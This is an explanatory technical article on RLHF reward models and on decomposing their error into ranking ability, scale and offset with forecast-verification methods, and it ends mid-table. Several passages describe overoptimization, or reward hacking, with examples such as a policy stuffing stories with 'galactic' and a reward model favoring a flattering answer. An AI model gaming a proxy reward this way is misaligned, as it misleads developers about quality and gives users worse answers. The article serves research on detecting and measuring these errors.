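# Splitting reward model error into ranking ability, scale and offset

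## Reward models and how a language model is trained on their scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers use this number to train a language model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first version of ChatGPT. RLHF suits tasks where quality is hard to specify. For example, it is hard to write a program that checks whether a condolence letter is tactful, but most people can pick the more tactful of two letters.

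Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The language model is called the policy during this last step, and the base policy is the model as it was before the step began.

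Preference-based reward models are now one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes such checks as the standard reward in those fields, partly because they withstand much longer training. For open-ended tasks, some developers have a second language model grade answers against a written rubric. A rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, so Baldo and colleagues still see a place for scores learned from preferences. *Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes grading by rubric but calls the single-score reward model the standard interface in RLHF.

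### From preferences to scores

A reward model is trained on comparisons, in which a labeler sees a prompt with two or more answers and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example in which someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The labeler preferred the Ramaphosa answer, and the training record consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The labeler judges only which answer is better, so the preferred answer may not be good. Some labelers also mark how strongly they prefer it, on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly keep only which answer was preferred, which discards the labeler's report of how much better it was.

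To train InstructGPT, an early assistant model, OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so a reward model has to fit choices that vary from person to person.

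The usual tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50 percent. A lead of 1 point gives 73 percent, a lead of 2 gives 88, and a lead of 4 gives 98.

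*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions about labelers that this formula requires. It assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, and that each labeler adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), the formula holds exactly. Real labelers differ in care and expertise, and Liu and colleagues describe variants of the model that multiply the score difference by a number for each labeler, larger for more consistent ones. Most reward models have no such multiplier, so labelers' consistency affects the scores themselves. Careless labeling therefore narrows the spread of the scores even when the answers differ just as much in quality.

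Reward modeling also has far less data per item than a sports league. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public chatbot ranking that compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 per model. An answer in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little to estimate its score, so the score has to be predicted from features of the text. To do this, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small layer that produces one number. The network can then score answers that no labeler has compared, though its accuracy on them depends on how well its training generalizes.

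Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices probable. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the network gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Each training step pushes to widen the gap with a strength equal to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.27 when the scores are in the right order and 0.73 when they are swapped. This strength never reaches zero, so if all labelers agreed on a pair, training would keep widening the gap for as long as it ran.

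Disagreement among labelers keeps the gap between two scores from growing indefinitely. If 73 labelers in 100 would choose the Ramaphosa answer, the average loss is 0.58 at a gap of 1, but 0.61 at a gap of 0.5 and 0.67 at a gap of 2. In principle, then, the loss determines how far apart two scores should be.

### What the comparisons leave open

The loss does not fix the level at which scores lie. Add a constant c to the score of every answer to a prompt, and it cancels:

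(r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b)

Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same probability, 0.73, and the same loss as scores of 1.5 and 0.5. Doubling the scores raises the probability to 0.88.

The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, states formally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't show whether a typical poem should score above a typical piece of arithmetic. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in pairing answers this way and argue for comparing answers across prompts, which would link the score levels of different prompts.

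Developers usually choose a zero point by convention. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that answers written by its labelers averaged 0. Such a shift changes every score by the same amount, so it sets the overall level but leaves the differences in level between prompts as the network learned them.

### Training against the score

The final step has a standard objective. The policy should reach a high average score without moving too far from the base policy:

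maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ base policy)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy produces, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the base policy's. To estimate it, one samples answers from the policy, subtracts each answer's log probability under the base policy from its log probability under the policy, and averages the differences. For an answer that has become twice as likely, the difference is log 2, about 0.69, which lowers the reward by 0.07 points when β is 0.1. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers. Its strength depends on the size of the scores, since doubling them all has the same effect as halving β. Lambert reports that many developers who train on checkable answers have dropped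 the penalty, though it remains common in RLHF.

Most algorithms for this objective are policy gradient methods with a baseline. For each prompt, the policy generates one or more answers, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts a reference value, the baseline, from each score to get the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

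The algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an additional network to predict the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average score of the other answers as each answer's baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the whole group's average from each score and, in its original form, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

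If four answers score 3, 2, 1 and 0, RLOO gives the best one an advantage of 3 − 1 = 2. GRPO gives it 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, or about 1.3 after dividing by the standard deviation. This division enlarges the updates on prompts where the scores barely differ, and some developers, including Baldo and colleagues, leave it out. Without it, GRPO's advantages are a constant multiple of RLOO's, three quarters in this example.

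Best-of-n needs no training at all. One draws n answers from the base policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. The procedure still shifts the distribution of answers that a user sees, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a formula for the distance:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

The KL for best-of-n comes to 0.64 with four answers, 1.8 with sixteen and 5.9 with a thousand. Researchers can therefore plot best-of-n and trained policies on the same axis, although equal KL does not mean that the two methods have optimized equally hard against the reward model.

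### The gold reward and overoptimization

Judging whether a score is wrong requires a standard to compare it with, called the gold reward. Ideally this is human judgement, but the differences between policies are often small, and measuring them at many points during training takes a great many labels. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters. This gold model labels pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learn from those labels. The gold model can later score any answer that a policy produces, with little effort.

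This setup is less realistic because all its reward models have the same architecture, so a mistake that the gold model shares with the models trained on its labels is not counted as one. A gold reward that is itself a Bradley–Terry model also has an arbitrary zero. Gao and colleagues shift every reward model so that the base policy's answers have an average score of 0. Without some such convention, the difference in level between a reward model and its gold standard is meaningless.

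A gold reward makes it possible to detect overoptimization, the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. For example, a reward model for short stories might be fitted to the choices of readers who liked vivid settings. Its scores would then depend partly on vividness and partly on words that often appeared in vivid stories. Early in training, the policy's stories improve and their scores rise. Later, the easy improvements run out, but the policy can still raise its score by using more of those words. Something similar happened in a creative-writing training run by Baldo and colleagues, where almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

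Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones from the same task. An overoptimized policy also earns high scores on new prompts, but the scores no longer reflect what people wanted. Answer quality typically rises before it falls, and Gao and colleagues fitted curves to this pattern.

### Three ways a score can be wrong

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the policy produces four answers. Answer A explains the scattering of sunlight correctly and briefly. B gives the same explanation but adds compliments to the user. C is vague, and D claims that the sky reflects the sea. The table lists each answer's gold reward, followed by the scores it receives from three faulty reward models.

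| | A | B | C | D | Average | Predicted chance that A beats B | Best-of-4 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 73% | A |
| Wrong order | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 27% | B |
| Wrong spread | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 88% | A |
| Wrong level | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 73% | A |

The model with the wrong order has an error in discrimination, the ability to separate better answers from worse ones. It orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, a ranking accuracy of 83 percent, and its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the gold reward. But it swaps the top two answers, so best-of-4 returns the flattering answer and loses a point of gold reward. Fixing this requires new information about the answers, because no formula applied to the numbers 2 and 3 can show that they should be swapped.

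The model with the wrong spread ranks everything correctly, but its scores are twice as far from the average as they should be. Halving those distances corrects the error. This is an example of recalibration, a fixed change made to the scores after training that keeps their order.

The error in level is an offset, here 2 points, and subtracting it corrects the scores. An offset may be the same for all prompts or differ between them. If this reward model scored every answer about the sky 2 points too high and every answer about tides 2 points too low, it would still order the answers to each question perfectly. But it would give the claim that the sky reflects the sea the same score as a tides answer whose gold reward is 4. Ranking accuracy within prompts does not measure this between-prompt error.

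Order and spread are not fully independent. The scores in the "wrong order" row have the same spread as the gold rewards, and their mean squared error is 0.5. Shrinking each score's distance from the average to 0.8 times its original value lowers the error to 0.45, even though A and B are still in the wrong order. When a reward model ranks imperfectly, its mean squared error is lowest if the spread of its scores equals the spread of the gold rewards multiplied by its correlation with them. Scale error is the difference between the scores' actual spread and this optimal spread.

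## How forecasters split an error score into parts

The rule for the best spread comes from forecast verification, the part of meteorology that compares forecasts with what happened. *Forecast verification*, a reference website by meteorologists, lists nine attributes of forecast quality identified by Allan Murphy, a pioneer of the field. In 1988 Murphy published a formula that splits squared error into parts for discrimination, scale and offset.

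### Murphy's identity

Let f be the forecast (for a reward model, the score) and g the outcome (the gold reward). Let s_f and s_g be their standard deviations and r their correlation. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (f − g)².

The average of any squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its average, so

MSE = variance of (f − g) + (mean f − mean g)²

The variance of a difference expands to

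variance of (f − g) = s_f² + s_g² − 2 r s_f s_g

Adding and subtracting r² s_g² turns part of this expression into a perfect square, (s_f − r s_g)², and leaves s_g² − r² s_g². Together these give

MSE = s_g²(1 − r²) + (s_f − r s_g)² + (mean f − mean g)²

The identity holds for any list of forecasts and outcomes. The first term depends on the forecasts only through their correlation with the outcomes, so it measures discrimination. The second term is the squared scale error, which Murphy called conditional bias, and the third is the squared offset, or unconditional bias.

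In the blue sky example, the gold rewards have a variance of 1.25. The reward model that swapped the top two answers has r = 0.8 and the same spread as the gold rewards. Its error of 0.5 therefore splits into 0.45 for discrimination (1.25 × 0.36) and 0.05 for scale (1.25 × 0.04).

On a scatter plot with forecasts on the horizontal axis and outcomes on the vertical axis, the best-fit straight line has a slope of r s_g / s_f, and the scale term is zero exactly when that slope is 1. A forecast one unit above the average forecast then goes with an outcome that is, on average, one unit above the average outcome. If the slope is 0.4, the outcome is on average only 0.4 units above, so the forecasts exaggerate. A forecaster whose predictions have no correlation with the weather should give the average every day, because every departure from it adds error.

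Dividing the identity by s_g² and subtracting the result from 1 gives a skill score:

skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_g)² − ((mean f − mean g)/s_g)²

Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for always predicting the average outcome, and negative for anything worse than that. Hydrologists call the same quantity Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency and use it to judge models of river flow. *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) restates Murphy's split in this form. The climate-prediction software climpred has separate functions for the score and for each of the two kinds of bias.

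### Potential and actual skill

Both subtracted terms are squares, so skill can never exceed r². A forecaster reaches r² by replacing each forecast with

mean g + (r s_g / s_f) × (f − mean f)

Recalibrating forecasts with a straight line removes the scale error and the offset but leaves the correlation, r, unchanged. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, concluded that the squared correlation measures potential rather than actual skill.

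They compared actual and potential skill on a small sample of forecasts of geopotential height (the altitude at which air pressure falls to a given value) for one to ten days ahead. After about four days, actual skill fell well below potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias. The weather model still produced distinct highs and lows that far ahead, but it could no longer predict them. Flatter maps would have had a smaller squared error but would have looked less like real weather.

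The skill of r² is only "potential" because forecasters have to estimate the slope and the averages from past cases, and these have to stay roughly the same in new ones. If r is negative, the formula reaches r² by reversing the order of the forecasts, so it is no longer recalibration in the sense of a change that keeps the order. The best straight line that keeps the order would then be flat, with a skill of 0. A curved adjustment can also achieve a skill above r², as an example below shows.

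### Two reward models with opposite faults

For example, two reward models might be compared with a gold reward that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Model A's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the gold reward, but a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Model B's scores have a correlation of 0.5, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the value that minimizes mean squared error at that correlation.

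| | Discrimination | Scale | Offset | MSE | MSE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 | (2 − 0.8)² = 1.44 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 2.05 | 0.36 |
| Model B | 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

B has a much lower raw error than A. A even does worse than a reward model that gives every answer a 0, which would have an error of 1. But recalibrating A only requires subtracting 0.5 from each score and multiplying the result by 0.4, so that a score of 3 becomes 1. This reduces A's error to 0.36, less than half of B's. Recalibrating B would not reduce its error.

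The multiplier does not have to be exact. Once the offset is removed, A has a lower error than B with any multiplier between about 0.09 and 0.71. Removing the offset alone is not enough, since it leaves A with an error of 1.80. Someone who chose between the two by raw squared error would reject A, which ranks answers better, because of an error that a multiplier and an offset can correct. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would pick the same answers from A before and after the correction.

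### A rival split and the right amount of spread

The variance of f − g also allows a different grouping. Gupta and colleagues add and subtract 2 s_f s_g instead of r² s_g², which gives

MSE = 2 s_f s_g(1 − r) + (s_f − s_g)² + (mean f − mean g)²

The total is the same, but the spread term is now zero when the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes, whatever the correlation. The two reward models look different under this split.

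| | Correlation term | Spread term | Offset term | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.05 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Model A, recalibrated | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.36 |

B had no scale error in Murphy's split, but in this one a third of its error comes from too little spread. B's correlation term is also smaller than A's, even though its correlation is worse, because the term includes s_f as a factor. Narrowing a model's scores therefore shrinks this term even if the model orders answers no better. Murphy's first term is the cleaner measure of discrimination because narrowing the scores does not change it.

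Gupta and colleagues had a practical reason to want s_g as the target. A river model tuned for the lowest squared error settles on a spread of r s_g, which is always too narrow, so it tends to understate floods and overstate low water. They therefore proposed a new criterion, now known as the Kling–Gupta efficiency:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (s_f/s_g − 1)² + (mean f/mean g − 1)²)

Whatever the correlation, the composite score is best when s_f = s_g. The ratio of averages suits river flow, which has a natural zero. It is useless for a reward model, because the zero of the gold reward is arbitrary and a gold average of 0 would mean dividing by zero. *Mean squared error, deconstructed* objects to composite scores more broadly, because how to combine the components is a subjective choice even if they make sense separately. It recommends splitting the squared error itself, and demonstrates this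 on three streamflow models at 1,021 river gauges in the United States.

The choice between the two targets depends on whether one reads the scatter plot from the forecast to the expected outcome or from the outcome to the expected forecast. Gupta and colleagues give an example from the Pitten River in Austria, where a model tuned for low squared error produced simulated flows that had a correlation of 0.86 with measured flows and 90 percent of their spread. The slope of measured flow against simulated flow was 0.96, so a simulated value was close to right on average. The slope of simulated flow against measured flow was 0.77, so when measured flow was 10 cubic meters per second higher, simulated flow was on average less than 8 higher.

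Matching the spreads does not fully fix this, because both slopes equal r when s_f = s_g. Raising the second slope to 1 would take a forecast spread of s_g / r, which is wider than the spread of the outcomes. For model B, the three possible target spreads are 0.5, 1 and 2.

Squared error is lowest for the narrowest of these spreads. Stretching B's scores to a standard deviation of 1 would raise the error from 0.75 to 1, no better than giving every answer the same score. But the narrow version may disappoint someone looking for outstanding answers, because an answer with a gold reward of 2 scores only 0.5 on average. Whether scores are too wide or too narrow therefore depends on what they are for. Defining scale error as the distance from r s_g means deciding that a score should be the best estimate of the gold reward.

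### Splitting the error of probability forecasts

An older family of splits deals with probability forecasts, such as a 70 percent chance of rain. The usual error measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes it as a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by stating the probability they believe.

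Murphy split this score in 1973, building on earlier work by the meteorologist Frederick Sanders. One sorts the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability and compares each group's probability with how often the event happened in that group:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its actual frequency, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes.

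Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain on half the days and 20 percent on the other half, and it rains on 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, and reliability is 0, so the Brier score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16. A second forecaster who sorts the days in the same way but says 100 and 0 percent has the same resolution, but the reliability term rises to 0.2² = 0.04, which worsens the score to 0.20.

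The uncertainty term matters when forecasters face different cases. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), a psychologist's review of these methods, describes two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. Only 10 percent of the first one's patients had the disease, against 45 percent of the second one's, so the uncertainty terms are 0.09 and 0.2475. Subtracting these from the scores leaves 0.04 and −0.0175, so the second diagnostician showed more skill despite having the worse Brier score.

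Murphy's 1973 split looks at each group separately, so it can capture a relation of any shape between forecasts and outcomes. Its weakness is that it treats the groups as labels, so forecasts can have perfect resolution without ranking the outcomes well. Yates points out that a stock analyst would have perfect resolution by forecasting an even multiple of 10 percent (such as 0, 20 or 40) for every day on which the Dow Jones rises and an odd multiple (such as 10, 30 or 50) for every other day.

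The split also needs several forecasts in each group. If every forecast is a different number, each group holds one case and its frequency is 0 or 1. Resolution is then perfect, and the reliability term equals the whole error. Analysts avoid this by sorting forecasts into bins, but the results depend on how they choose the bins.

Yates proposed a split that needs no groups:

Brier score = variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts − 2 × covariance + offset²

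The covariance, which equals r s_f s_g, measures how far the forecasts move together with the outcomes, and Yates called it the heart of forecasting skill. Yates's decomposition is the expression reached halfway through the derivation of Murphy's 1988 identity, before completing the square. It works for continuous scores, but it cannot detect a curved relationship between forecasts and outcomes because it uses only averages, variances and a covariance.

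The variance of the forecasts is hard to interpret in this version. It adds to the error, but a forecaster who never varies also has no covariance, which reduces it. Yates computed the smallest variance that would permit the observed covariance and treated the rest as excess, caused by reactions to things unrelated to the event. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have excess variance. The careful rain forecaster above, whose stated probabilities match the frequencies perfectly, has a forecast variance of 0.09, of which 0.058 counts as excess.

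*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) regroups the terms so that none can be negative. The result has the same form as the split by Gupta and colleagues, with a mismatch in variance, a shortfall in covariance and an offset. Hebling Vieira concludes that forecasters should match the variability of the outcomes while keeping the correlation as high as possible. This advice is misleading unless the forecasts are perfect. To match the variability of rain, the careful forecaster would have to switch to forecasts of 100 and 0 percent, which raises the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.20.

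### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

The modern form of the split replaces groups with a comparison of three forecasts. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, score the original forecast, a recalibrated version of it, and a constant forecast that uses no information about the individual case. From these they compute

- miscalibration = error of the original − error of the recalibrated version
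- discrimination = error of the constant − error of the recalibrated version
- uncertainty = error of the constant

so that the total error is miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty. The recalibrated version replaces each forecast with the average outcome among all cases that received that forecast. The same recipe works for other targets, such as a median or the level that losses will exceed on one day in a hundred, provided that the scoring function fits the target. For squared error, the miscalibration part further divides into the squared offset and a remainder.

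If the average outcome rises in a straight line with the forecast, the remainder is Murphy's scale term and discrimination is r² s_g². Model A then has an uncertainty of 1, a discrimination of 0.64 and a miscalibration of 1.69, so its error is again 1 − 0.64 + 1.69 = 2.05. High discrimination is good here because it is subtracted from the error. The website *Forecast verification* keeps the older terms and calls this property "resolution". It uses "discrimination" for how much the forecasts differ between kinds of outcome.

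The general version gives a different result when the relation is curved. Suppose four answers have gold rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a reward model scores them 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The order is correct, and taking logarithms recovers the gold rewards exactly. But the correlation is only 0.82, and Murphy's 1988 identity puts 0.40 of the error under discrimination, which suggests that no recalibration could remove it. The reward model that preferred the flattering answer about the sky had almost the same correlation, 0.8, because it ordered answers wrongly, so correlation alone cannot distinguish a curved scale from wrong ordering.

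Gneiting and Resin find such curves in data using isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never slopes downward. The algorithm sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each outcome in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher average than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their joint average, until no such pair remains. This handles the 1-to-1,000 example without anyone having to specify a logarithm. It cannot reproduce a relation that rises and then falls; the fitted curve goes flat instead.

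Isotonic regression is so flexible that it can fit chance variation as well as real patterns. With only the four sky answers, it merges the two swapped answers, gives each 2.5, and leaves an error of 0.125, compared with 0.45 for a straight line. Most of the difference comes from fitting four points too closely. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, therefore prefer a straight line. This also let them derive tests for whether two forecasters differ in one component by more than chance would explain. Their method misses curves unless the analyst adds higher powers of the forecast, such as its square, to the regression. They found no sign of a curve in their own data.

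That data included forecasts between 2008 and 2022 of how much the price of a stock index future would vary from one day to the next. One model used trading data from within each day, and the other was GARCH, a standard model.

| Model | Error | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With intraday data | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 8.473 |
| GARCH | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 8.473 |

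The model with intraday data was clearly more accurate, yet it failed a standard calibration test that GARCH passed. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking regulators, who rely on calibration tests, could reject the better forecast. The miscalibration in their data was too small to change which model had the lower total error, but in the made-up case of models A and B it was large enough to reverse the order, so its effect has to be calculated each time.

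Miscalibration decided the ranking in a recent comparison of weather forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the European weather center's main physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The error measure counted only the part of each forecast or outcome beyond the previous record. Discrimination was similar for all four models, though somewhat lower for one AI model. Most of the difference in error came from miscalibration, which rose sharply for the physics-based model as it forecast further ahead. That model predicted 52 percent more heat records than occurred, while the AI models predicted 40 to 63 percent fewer.

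These results partly reflect the disagreement over the right spread. Developers typically train AI weather models to minimize squared or absolute error, which favors forecasts near the middle of what might happen. A physics-based model instead computes one possible course of the weather, with extremes as large as real ones. Biegert and colleagues therefore caution that it may not be appropriate to expect calibration in this sense from a physics-based model. The physics-based model generally did best on a measure limited to cases where a record was broken, because that measure didn't penalize false alarms.

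*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates two possible sources of the error that remains after recalibration. One is information that the forecaster had but lost in reducing each case to a single number. The other is uncertainty that would remain even with every known feature of the case. If a reward model scored answers by length alone, it would give the same number to a good answer and a bad one of equal length, and no function of that number could tell them apart. The paper recommends recalibrating on fresh data first, then working on the features or the model if most of the error comes from lost information.

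### Bias, information and noise

None of these splits shows whether a weak correlation arises because a forecaster lacks the relevant facts or because they have them and still give a different answer each time. In 2021 Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed a split that addresses this, using bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low, information is the variation in forecasts that relates to the outcome, and noise is the variation that does not.

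The distinction matters because averaging can remove noise but cannot supply information. After recalibration, model A has an error of 0.36. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to each score doubles the error to 0.72. The correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.64 and the spread grows from 0.8 to 1, so Murphy's identity attributes 0.59 of the error to discrimination and 0.13 to scale. Recalibration can remove only the 0.13, but averaging many noisy scores of the same answer would bring the error back to 0.36.

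Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied the split to language models that forecast news events. They trained five copies of an open-weight model on 7,076 questions and tested them on 965 others. Each copy's reward was a different proper scoring rule, and all five rules favor honest probabilities. The copies trained on the Brier score and on a logarithmic score ended up almost level, with Brier scores of 0.165 compared with 0.186 for the untrained model, but they improved in different ways. The Brier-trained copy gained more information than any other copy and reduced noise very little, whereas much of the log-trained copy's improvement came from lower noise.

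This contrast remained when Turtel and colleagues repeated those two training runs with three random seeds. The other three copies were each trained only once, so their profiles are less certain.

The split into bias, information and noise also assumes more than the others do. Murphy's identity is algebra and holds for any data, whereas these three parts are estimated from a statistical model that assumes normally distributed hidden quantities behind both the forecasts and the events. The parts add up to the improvement that the statistical model implies, which differed from the measured improvement by one to two percent of the untrained model's Brier score. The statistical model has no separate term for a curve, so if the forecasts bend in a way it does not allow for, the distortion ends up in one of the three parts or in the gap between the implied and measured improvement.

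## What changes when the forecast is a reward score

A temperature forecast and a thermometer reading are both in degrees, so subtracting one from the other gives the forecast's error. Biegert and colleagues needed such readings to work out which weather models predicted too many records and which too few. A reward score has no natural unit, and no instrument measures the gold reward of a poem. Developers usually have only data on which answers people preferred. Murphy's identity still applies to reward scores, but developers cannot calculate every quantity in it from preference data.

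### What comparisons reveal

Comparisons reveal order most directly. If labelers choose answer A over answer B more than half the time, and their mistakes do not favor either side, A has the higher gold reward. Enough comparisons give the full order of the answers to a prompt.

Pairwise comparisons reveal how far apart the rewards of two answers are only because labelers make mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what a learner could infer from unlimited data. A labeler who never errs prefers an answer with reward 3 to one with reward 2 as reliably as to one with reward 0, so these choices don't reveal the size of the gaps. A labeler whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula misranks answers more often when their rewards are close, so the error rate shows how far apart the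 rewards are.

The scale of reward scores depends on how consistent the labelers are, since careless labeling narrows the gaps between scores. Comparisons determine only the product of the labelers' consistency and the difference in quality between two responses, so separating the two factors requires outside information about the labelers.

The ratio between two reward gaps depends on the form of noise assumed in labelers' choices. Sun and colleagues describe an alternative to Bradley–Terry, the Thurstone model, in which labelers' errors follow a normal distribution. Choice rates of 73 and 98 percent correspond to gaps of 1 and 4 points under Bradley–Terry, but 0.62 and 2.10 under a standard version of the Thurstone model. The larger gap is then 3.4 times the smaller, instead of 4 times. Skalse and colleagues caution that under many other kinds of noise, the sizes of the gaps could not be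 recovered from choices at all.

Sun and colleagues don't regard this as a serious loss. They argue that a reward model only has to preserve the order of the answers, and they propose training an ordinary classifier to do that. This is correct for best-of-n, which uses only the order. But a policy produces many answers with different probabilities, and order alone does not determine which mixture is better. Suppose three answers have gold rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and a reward model scores them 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average gold reward of 1 and an average score of 2. A policy that gives the best and worst answers equally often averages 1.5 on both. The worse policy gets the higher average score even though the reward model ranks all three answers correctly. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models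 can agree on every ranking and still lead to different policies under a KL penalty.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt contain no information about that prompt's offset, because the offset cancels in the loss. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give an example with two prompts in *PerSPL*. The preferred and rejected answers score 101 and 100 on the first prompt, and 1 and 0 on the second. Both pairs are in the right order, but the preferred answer to the second prompt scores far below the rejected answer to the first. Xu and colleagues label single answers as good or bad using one cutoff for all prompts, so they add a training penalty that pulls each pair's average score toward 0.

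### Splitting the error prompt by prompt

Since preference pairs constrain the gaps within a prompt but not its level, a useful split of the error separates these first. For each prompt x, let mean f_x be the average score of its answers and mean g_x their average gold reward. The first step of Murphy's derivation, applied to each prompt separately, gives

MSE = E_x[(mean f_x − mean g_x)²] + E_x[variance of (f − g) within x]

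where E_x means the average over prompts. The first term is the between-prompt error and the second is the within-prompt error. Murphy's identity then divides the variance for each prompt:

variance of (f − g) within x = s_gx²(1 − r_x²) + (s_fx − r_x s_gx)²

Here s_fx and s_gx are the standard deviations of the scores and gold rewards among the answers to prompt x, and r_x is their correlation. The full split is

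MSE = E_x[(mean f_x − mean g_x)²] + E_x[s_gx²(1 − r_x²)] + E_x[(s_fx − r_x s_gx)²]

These terms measure offset, discrimination and scale. The offset term is the sum of the squared overall offset and the variance of the offsets across prompts. Adding the same constant to every score cannot remove this variance.

Using one multiplier for all prompts may also leave some scale error. If the scores are twice as spread out as they should be on one prompt and half as spread out on another, no single multiplier corrects both.

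The offset term requires a gold reward whose levels are comparable across prompts. Human ratings on a fixed scale roughly meet this condition. A gold reward model trained on preference pairs does not, because its training doesn't determine the overall level of its scores for each prompt. The ranking and scale terms can still be used with such a model if its scores are in the same unit as those of the reward model being evaluated.

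### When a pooled correlation misleads

Researchers often pool the answers to all prompts and compute one correlation, which can be a poor measure of ranking ability. For example, suppose four answers explain why the sky is blue and four explain the tides, and the policy is more accurate about tides.

| | Sky answers | Tides answers | Pooled correlation | Ranking accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
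| Gold reward | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 7, 6, 5, 4 | | |
| Right levels, random order | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 6, 4, 7, 5 | 0.76 | 50% |
| Right order, swapped levels | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | −0.52 | 100% |

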